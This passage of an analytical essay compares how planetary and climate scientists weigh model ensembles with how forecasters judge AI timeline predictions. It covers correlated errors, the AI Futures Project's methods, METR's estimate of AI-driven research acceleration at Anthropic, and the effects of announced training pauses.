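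variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n−1)·ρs²] / n² = s²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Adding models shrinks the term (1−ρ)/n but leaves ρ untouched. The result is the same as averaging a smaller number of fully independent models:

equivalent number = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 6 models | 40 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
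| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.6, six models provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and another 34 add almost nothing. Adding one model whose errors are unrelated to the others' would help far more.

The spread among the models is also misleading, because a shared error moves all their results together. At the same correlation, the expected variance among the six results is only 0.4s². An analyst who assumed the models were independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.26s for their average, less than a third of the true figure of 0.82s.

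Comparing the models with one another is not enough to estimate ρ, because an error they all share does not affect the differences between them. Estimating ρ also requires observations, which climate scientists have for Earth. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared 24 climate models with the climate of the twentieth century and estimated that they were worth only about eight independent ones. By the formula above, an average correlation of just 0.09 would cause that reduction.

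Shared ancestry is part of the explanation. In 2013, Reto Knutti and colleagues used the similarities between models' results to draw a family tree, and models from the same institution or with shared components tended to appear on neighbouring branches. For example, Norway's climate model descends from the American model behind ExoCAM, and an Australian one uses the Met Office's atmosphere model. But Pennell and Reichler found similarities between unrelated models too. Modellers have similar computers, which limit how finely they can divide the atmosphere, and their models leave out many of the same small-scale processes.

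### Is agreement evidence at all?

Philosophers have debated whether robustness, meaning agreement among models with different assumptions, is a reason to believe a result. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that it can be, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He reasoned that every model of a living population simplifies, so biologists should study a problem using several models that simplify it differently. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

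Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement proves a result only if at least one of the models is true, which scientists rarely know. If all the models are false, they may agree because they share a false assumption. Orzack and Sober also questioned what it means for models of the same system to be independent.

Wendy Parker asked this question about climate forecasts in 2011. One of Parker's tests is whether the models would be more likely to agree on a claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose they would agree 90% of the time if it were true, but also 60% of the time if it were false, because they share an assumption. Their agreement should then raise confidence in the claim from 50% to only 60%. If they would agree just 10% of the time when the claim was false, confidence should rise to 90%. Parker allowed that agreement could be evidence, but concluded that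 scientists generally hadn't shown that their sets of climate models met the necessary conditions.

Elisabeth Lloyd was more favourable to counting agreement among models as evidence. Climate models differ in many details but share a causal core, in which greenhouse gases trap heat. Scientists have tested that core, and various parts of individual models, against many kinds of observation. Lloyd argued that when such models agree, the combined evidence for their parts supports the core they share.

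Lloyd's argument works well for the dry cases in THAI, because laboratory measurements support how the models treat gas absorption. It is less useful for clouds under a red star, where nobody has comparable measurements. It also makes Orzack and Sober's objection easier to handle, because a shared assumption is a weakness only when it lacks evidence of its own, as in mantle models that share an untested rule for how a lid breaks.

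### Which milestone, and by when?

Agreement or disagreement among AI forecasts is meaningful only if they describe the same event. The table compares three recent sources. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported on 19 November that Sentinel, a group of forecasters, had changed its predicted date. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events, mainly in geopolitics). The panel's figures come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

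| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
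| Sentinel, November | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Panel's experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel's superforecasters, April–May | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The AI must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

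The condition "before 2100" also matters, because the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Panelists were also predicting other panelists' opinions, which may lag behind the technology. Confusion over this kind of question had already led to an error in the panel's first results, which the Forecasting Research Institute corrected after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed it out.

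An AI could replace AI researchers without matching the best lawyers and accountants, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is compatible with the panel's AGI in 2050. The forecasts do conflict over the AI Futures Project's other milestone, an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Such an AI would probably meet the panel's standard of ability, leaving only the conditions of cost, commercial release and recognition by the panel. The project's forecasters give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the median expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Sentinel's date is hard to place because "superhuman AI" could refer to either of the project's milestones.

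The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of forecaster. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The 2047 date matches the superforecasters' median only by coincidence, since the milestones differ. FutureSearch, which charts how individual forecasters change their minds, applies one definition of AGI to all of them but concedes that it fits some of them somewhat loosely.

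A median also leaves out a lot of variation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The spread of the experts' medians reflects only the disagreement.

### Six methods and one report

The AI Futures Project used several methods to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in November. Lifland and colleagues give these results.

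| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
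| The project's main model, using only runs that match METR's estimate of current acceleration | February 2027 |

All the dates fall within about a year and a half, but the methods behind them overlap. The first method is a simplified version of the project's main model, and several rely on data about a single company, Anthropic. The date from Davidson's model is conditional on software progress accelerating by itself, which is the point in dispute. The same small team chose the methods and their settings.

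METR's investigation of Anthropic was the greatest single influence. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15 before, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues adopted this figure, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

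The 1.7 figure is sensitive to both inputs. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tests were, its estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI's share stays at 80%, AI alone would make progress between 1.08 and 2.5 times as fast. If the overall speed-up is 1.9 but AI's share is only half, the result is 1.45. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check that step. An error in METR's estimate would weaken several of the project's methods, along with every other forecast that relies on it.

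Lloyd's argument partly supports the forecasts. They share the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, and the evidence for this includes staff surveys, Anthropic's estimate of how much of its work Claude leads, and OpenAI's tests on research tasks. These measure different things, though they come mostly from two companies. They support the claim that this feedback exists much better than they support any particular forecast year.

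### Why more runs do not help

A Monte Carlo simulation, such as Tadepalli's with 200,000 random draws, varies only a model's inputs, so it can't show the effect of a mechanism the model leaves out.

Suppose one model forecasts a milestone in 2028, with a standard deviation of one year, and a differently built model forecasts 2040, with a standard deviation of two. If the two are equally credible, the combined variance has two parts:

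- **Within the models**, the average variance is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5.
- **Between the models**, each forecast is six years from their mean, so the variance is 6² = 36.

The total variance is 38.5, so the standard deviation is about 6.2 years. Someone who ran only the earlier model would report a standard deviation of one year, and a million more runs would not change that figure.

The AI Futures Project ran into this problem in November. In August, even under its most aggressive assumptions, Daniel Kokotajlo's, fewer than 4% of runs had AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by then. To produce the February 2027 date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the new estimate.

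That procedure is correct if the model has the right equations and reality turned out to be one of its less likely runs. But the surprise could also mean that the equations are wrong, and then the surviving runs may match the present for the wrong reasons and forecast poorly. Lifland and colleagues considered this possibility and looked for changes to the model's settings and structure that would explain the miss, but could not reach a strong conclusion. Adding a second condition, that AI was making progress only 1.2 times as fast in May, moved the forecast later.

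### Average, weight, or keep apart?

Averaging forecasts works well when their errors are independent and they cluster around one answer. It works badly in the example above, where the average, 2034, is six standard deviations from one model's forecast and three from the other's. 2034 is therefore very unlikely under both models, and a planner who prepared for it would be unprepared for the year either one predicts.

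Weighting can give more influence to better models and less to near-copies. In 2017, Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula for climate models that does both:

weight of model i ∝ e^(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / [1 + Σ e^(−(S_ij/σ_S)²)]

D_i is how far model i is from observations, S_ij is how far it is from another model j, and the sum covers all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how small each distance must be to count as close. If two models are identical and the rest are very different, each of the pair gets half the weight it would have had alone. The formula can also lower the weight of models that are similar because they are accurate, so the choice of σ_S matters.

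The past performance of AI forecasts is hard to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The panel's answers on time horizons fit this pattern. In the spring survey, the median expert and superforecaster expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

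This is a good reason to give the superforecasters less weight on AI than their reputation suggests, since they earned that reputation mostly on other subjects. It is a weaker reason to trust whoever forecast the fastest progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities their scenario had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. A ranking of forecasters at the end of 2025 would have favoured more cautious people than a ranking in November 2026.

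The record is also short, and its outcomes are correlated. Many of the forecasts that Todd scored depended on the same surge in AI progress, so someone who habitually expects fast progress could have done well on all of them without any insight. Forecasters can also share a bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected advanced AI fairly soon. They did well on tests related to AI research, but their success would be little evidence of how accurate people with a different outlook are.

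Reporting separate scenarios avoids the need for weights. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts this way, as military planners treat contingencies, and choosing in advance which observations should prompt a change of plan. For example, they think anyone who assumes slow progress would have to reconsider if AI automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, about half of that threshold.

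One drawback of scenarios is that they don't show how to divide a limited budget. A planner who treats 2027 and 2050 as equally serious has implicitly given them equal weight. For the forecasts compared here, separate scenarios with rough probabilities seem better than a single average, because the dates depend on different assumptions about whether AI research will accelerate, and an average would hide that.

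### What moved the forecasts in 2026?

The AI Futures Project's dates changed in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague moved theirs later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their dates only slightly, though they added new evidence about revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The much larger change that followed METR's report came less than three months later.

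Some reported changes in forecasts were not real. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says news outlets mistook the default forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. An average forecast can also change because different people are answering. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by comparing answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and nine months later.

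The experts and superforecasters had rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These small increases came months before METR examined Anthropic, so that report can't have caused them.

METR's report was new evidence for people outside Anthropic, but it was a single source. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their dates in response to it. If five forecasters move their dates by a year after reading the same report, their agreement shows that five people found it convincing, but it doesn't provide five separate measurements of AI progress. The agreement would count for more if some of them had reached the same date without the report.

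Mowshowitz thinks most of these people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their internal work was advancing. If so, part of November's change was a late reaction to evidence that was already available, and many forecasters moved together because one prominent report persuaded them. Mowshowitz also worries that some overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

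There is some direct evidence that forecasters imitate each other. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* treats recent changes in other forecasters' timelines as a reason to update now. This is reasonable when those forecasters have better information, but it can lead to double counting. If one forecaster updates because of METR's report and a second updates because the first did, a third who counts both has counted the report twice.

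Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and so regard their shared movement towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. The methods do differ, but people who answer surveys or trade in prediction markets can read the models' results. Sarma and colleagues also thank both Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, for feedback. None of this shows that anyone copied a forecast, but it makes the approaches less independent than described.

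The timing of Sentinel's move from 2031 to about 2028 is consistent with a response to METR's report but doesn't establish that it was one. Forecasters could make such cases clearer by also publishing, with each update, the date they would have predicted without the newest shared source.

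## Can lessons about planets be applied to AI at all?

Super-Earths obey known physical laws, and forecasts don't affect them. AI development depends on the decisions of companies, governments and researchers, who keep changing the tests they use to measure it. These differences rule out some comparisons, such as estimating when AI will automate research from how long scientists have argued about super-Earths. The case for borrowing planetary scientists' ways of checking models is stronger, but it faces several objections.

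### Physical laws and fitted trends

The equations for convection in a mantle follow from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. No comparable law makes AI's time horizon double every few months. The doubling is a regularity in test results, and it could stop at any time without contradicting anything scientists know.

However, the two teams of 2007 agreed about the conservation of energy. They disagreed because they added different assumptions to it, such as how the mantle is heated and whether larger planets have thinner plates. These assumptions resemble AI scaling laws. Geophysicists get the exponent for plate thickness from simplified theory and simulations, AI researchers get theirs from training runs, and both have to assume that the exponent holds at scales nobody has tested. Sensitivity analysis examines such assumptions, so it is as useful for AI as for planets.

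The objection still has some force. Plausible values of r, the returns to research, span a much wider range than those of the exponents in mantle models. Physics can also reduce the effect of a wrong input, as it did in simulations of massive planets where rock that was too viscous to flow warmed up until it softened. AI forecasters have few such firm constraints. No company can train a model on more chips than exist, but no established law limits what a better algorithm could do with those chips. A sensitivity analysis of an AI forecast therefore has to cover wider ranges and will rule out fewer answers.

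### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a more general problem in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Toxicologists test suspected poisons on rats because they can't ethically test them on people. To apply the results to people, they need to know that rats and people respond in the same way. But if they knew how people respond, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) traces the idea to a 1996 work by LaFollette and Shanks.

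Valencia and colleagues' argument from Earth to super-Earths has this problem, because nobody can check that the same thing weakens plates on both without learning much of what the argument is meant to predict. Estimates of r have it too, since the most direct way to find out whether they apply to automated research is to automate research.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a process where an important difference is likely. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, describes how this worked for aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice, so they needed to know which animal was the better guide to people. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. Researchers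 concluded that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in people.

Planetary scientists can likewise look at a single stage for signs such as granite, which forms on Earth when crust melts repeatedly. In AI research, the stage most likely to change is testing ideas. Automated researchers could produce far more ideas without any increase in the computing power available to test them. Companies can study this stage now, while AI does only part of the work.

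Khosrowi points out that the circle is a matter of degree. The more a conclusion rests on direct evidence about the target, the less the original evidence contributes. Marin's forecast of a large model's loss was most useful before the training run began. By the end, it was useful only as a test of the forecasting method. Forecasts of research automation will probably also become less useful as direct evidence accumulates, with the best evidence arriving when there is least time left to prepare.

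The comparison between planets and AI may also be circular, because we seem to need to know how AI forecasts fail before we can decide that planetary lessons apply to them. This is a serious problem for claims about outcomes, such as how often confident predictions come true, but it is less serious for methods, because anyone can inspect the models. For example, a reader can find the threshold at r = 1 in the equations of a takeoff model, and plausible values of r on both sides of it, before AI automates anything. Only a record of scored forecasts can show whether the methods make AI forecasts more accurate.

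### Can anyone verify these models?

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that no model of a natural system can be verified, meaning shown to be true. A model of groundwater or a planet is an open system, because its inputs are incomplete and something outside the model can always affect the result. It differs from a closed system such as a mathematical proof, whose premises contain everything that bears on the conclusion.

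A good match with observations doesn't verify a model, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel unnoticed, as Sagan's errors about carbon dioxide and water vapour on Venus partly did. Oreskes and colleagues were writing about the earth sciences, but they thought the same was no doubt true of many economic and AI models. If so, neither planetary scientists nor AI researchers can verify their models, and nobody can dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that only planetary models are verifiable.

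Oreskes and colleagues' argument proves less than it seems to, because it also implies that nobody can verify the Newtonian mechanics engineers use to design bridges. They accept that evidence can confirm a model to some degree, and that varied evidence confirms it more strongly. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a close fit to past data as proof, but it isn't a reason to give up modelling.

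A review examined five studies that compared groundwater predictions with what happened later. None of the models had predicted accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or something driving it had changed. Several of the models relied on short records that missed much of the natural variation. The record of AI time horizons is also short. It covers 2019 to 2026, when spending, staff and computing power all grew quickly, so it contains little evidence about what would happen if one of them stopped growing.

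Oreskes and colleagues also criticize the practice of fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. The model usually does poorly on the test, so the modeller readjusts it to fit that part of the data too. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". The February 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues gave for a superhuman AI researcher has this weakness, because the runs behind it match METR's latest estimate by construction and only later data can test them.

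### When forecasts change the outcome

Astronomers' models of Venus had no effect on how hot it was, but AI companies and governments can read a forecast about AI and act on it, which may prevent what it describes or bring it about sooner. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes, and uses it to argue that people should lobby AI companies and California's government for a slowdown or pause within 6 to 12 months. If the lobbying worked, superintelligence would arrive later partly because people had believed the forecast.

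At least one AI company has already changed its plans over safety concerns. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects in areas such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

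The announcement doesn't show that any particular forecast influenced Anthropic, though a company that expected slow progress would have had less reason to accept the delay. Events can also lead companies to delay. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own training.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and adds that this is probably slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in a race and the project was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive.

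Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei has proposed a general waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives the project's median estimates of how much such waits would delay two milestones.

| Wait for each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
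| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result is not an independent check. In that model, each day of waiting postpones superintelligence by more than two days, presumably because the wait recurs with every new AI model. The project estimates that each day of the single pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only one to two hours.

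The estimate for the pretraining delay is low largely because Anthropic's other research continues. If progress depended mainly on larger pretraining runs, the same delay could postpone dangerous capabilities by up to six weeks. The estimated effect of a pause therefore depends on how far software can improve without larger training runs, which is also a disputed question in the takeoff models.

Forecasters can allow for reactions by stating conditions, as the AI Futures Project did when it assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend also forecasting how the dates would change under different policies. However, a condition could be used to excuse a wrong forecast. If AI has not automated AI research by the end of 2027, someone could blame Anthropic's delay. That excuse would be weak because the project published its estimate beforehand, and two or three days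 can't explain a miss of several months.

AI development could also change its own causes, even if nobody read any forecasts. Steel discusses an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone benefited. But landowners then had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Wages fell, and landowners no longer needed to attract workers with feasts and bonuses. Even accurate knowledge of the village economy before the project would have been a poor guide to how it worked afterwards.

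Automated research could change r in a similar way. Planets have feedbacks too, as when a hotter mantle becomes less viscous, but the physical laws behind them don't change. AI forecasters therefore need to re-estimate r as AI takes over more of the research, whereas planetary scientists can keep using a well-measured property of rock.

### Faster data, changing tests

Forecasters may still need methods from planetary science, a field with little data, even though AI researchers get new results every month. A super-Earth will be much the same when a better telescope is ready, but AI can change substantially during a single study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in that time.

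Outsiders also can't see some of the most important AI data. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up falls from about 2x for Anthropic's models to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other companies.

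Frequent data allow forecasters to make many short-term predictions and learn from their mistakes. It helps if they publish their reasoning as well as the dates they predict. Khosrowi counts an extrapolation as successful only if its conclusion is both justified and accurate, so naming the right year by luck would not count.

Another objection is that AI tests change as people use them. Measuring the temperature of Venus did not alter it, but developers can train an AI for a popular test, and its questions can leak into the training data. Either can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions to some tests every month and strictly controlling access to others. Forecasters also change what they measure. In August, Lifland and colleagues adopted AI's effect on programmers' speed as their preferred measure, partly because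 it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would be enough for AI to replace programmers.

Planetary scientists have also had to deal with unreliable measurements, such as the conflicting American and Soviet observations of Venus in 1961. They can investigate such a conflict by pointing both instruments at the same source. Similarly, AI researchers can give old models the new tests to see how scores on the old and new tests compare. This doesn't correct for training aimed at a particular test, so researchers also need tests that developers have never seen.

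### One argument, link by link

One common argument for rapid change has three links: time horizons keep growing, AI therefore automates AI research, and progress then accelerates. The table below, which is the author's own analysis, applies to each link the questions that planetary scientists learned to ask of their models. The required ranges are rough because nobody has established them.

| Link | Range observed | Range required | Deciding assumption | Most plausible change of regime | Measurement that would separate rival models |
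|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons keep growing | Up to about a work week, on tasks with clear criteria for success | Perhaps a work year, though no finite horizon may be enough | Whether growth is exponential, faster than exponential, or levels off | Developers run short of long tasks that a program can check | Success on projects of a month or more, including ones that require judgment |
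| AI automates AI research | Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 | Nearly all of it, including choosing what to study | How much the work left to people slows the rest | The remaining work depends mainly on judgment | A research team's output as people hand over one kind of task at a time |
| Progress accelerates | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, with people still involved | A pace that keeps rising with fixed computing power, so r above 1 | Whether research labour can replace computing power | Experiments become scarcer than ideas | The pace of progress when AI labour grows but computing power for experiments doesn't |

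A work year is about 50 times as long as a work week. Going from a week-long time horizon to a year-long one would take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but more than three years if it doubles every seven months. Even then, the second link would not follow automatically, because an AI might complete a year-long programming project that a program can check and still be poor at choosing research questions.

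The links also affect one another. If AI is already speeding up research, it is part of why time horizons are growing, and progress can accelerate before AI has automated nearly everything. Multiplying the links' probabilities can therefore be misleading. If each of the three links has a 60% chance of holding, the whole argument has about a 22% chance if they are independent, but the chance could be as high as 60% if they tend to hold or fail together.

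Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers:

1. AI ability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If better algorithms alone have doubled the pace of progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
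3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speed-up now needed may be about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly close match. But the second step assumes that labour can replace compute fairly well, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If algorithms are now improving 2.5 times as fast as before, and labour and compute have equal weights, then an elasticity of 1 requires labour to be about 6 times as fast, ignoring the third step. More labour could then keep speeding up progress without limit. With an elasticity of 0.61, labour has to be about 30 times as fast, and even unlimited labour could make progress only another 18% faster.

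The staff's figure of 12 lies between 6 and 30, so we can't use it to tell which elasticity is right, especially since self-reports are unreliable. The same doubling of progress could therefore come early in a long acceleration or near its limit. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a limit close to the present pace, but outsiders can't check much of the data behind METR's assessment.
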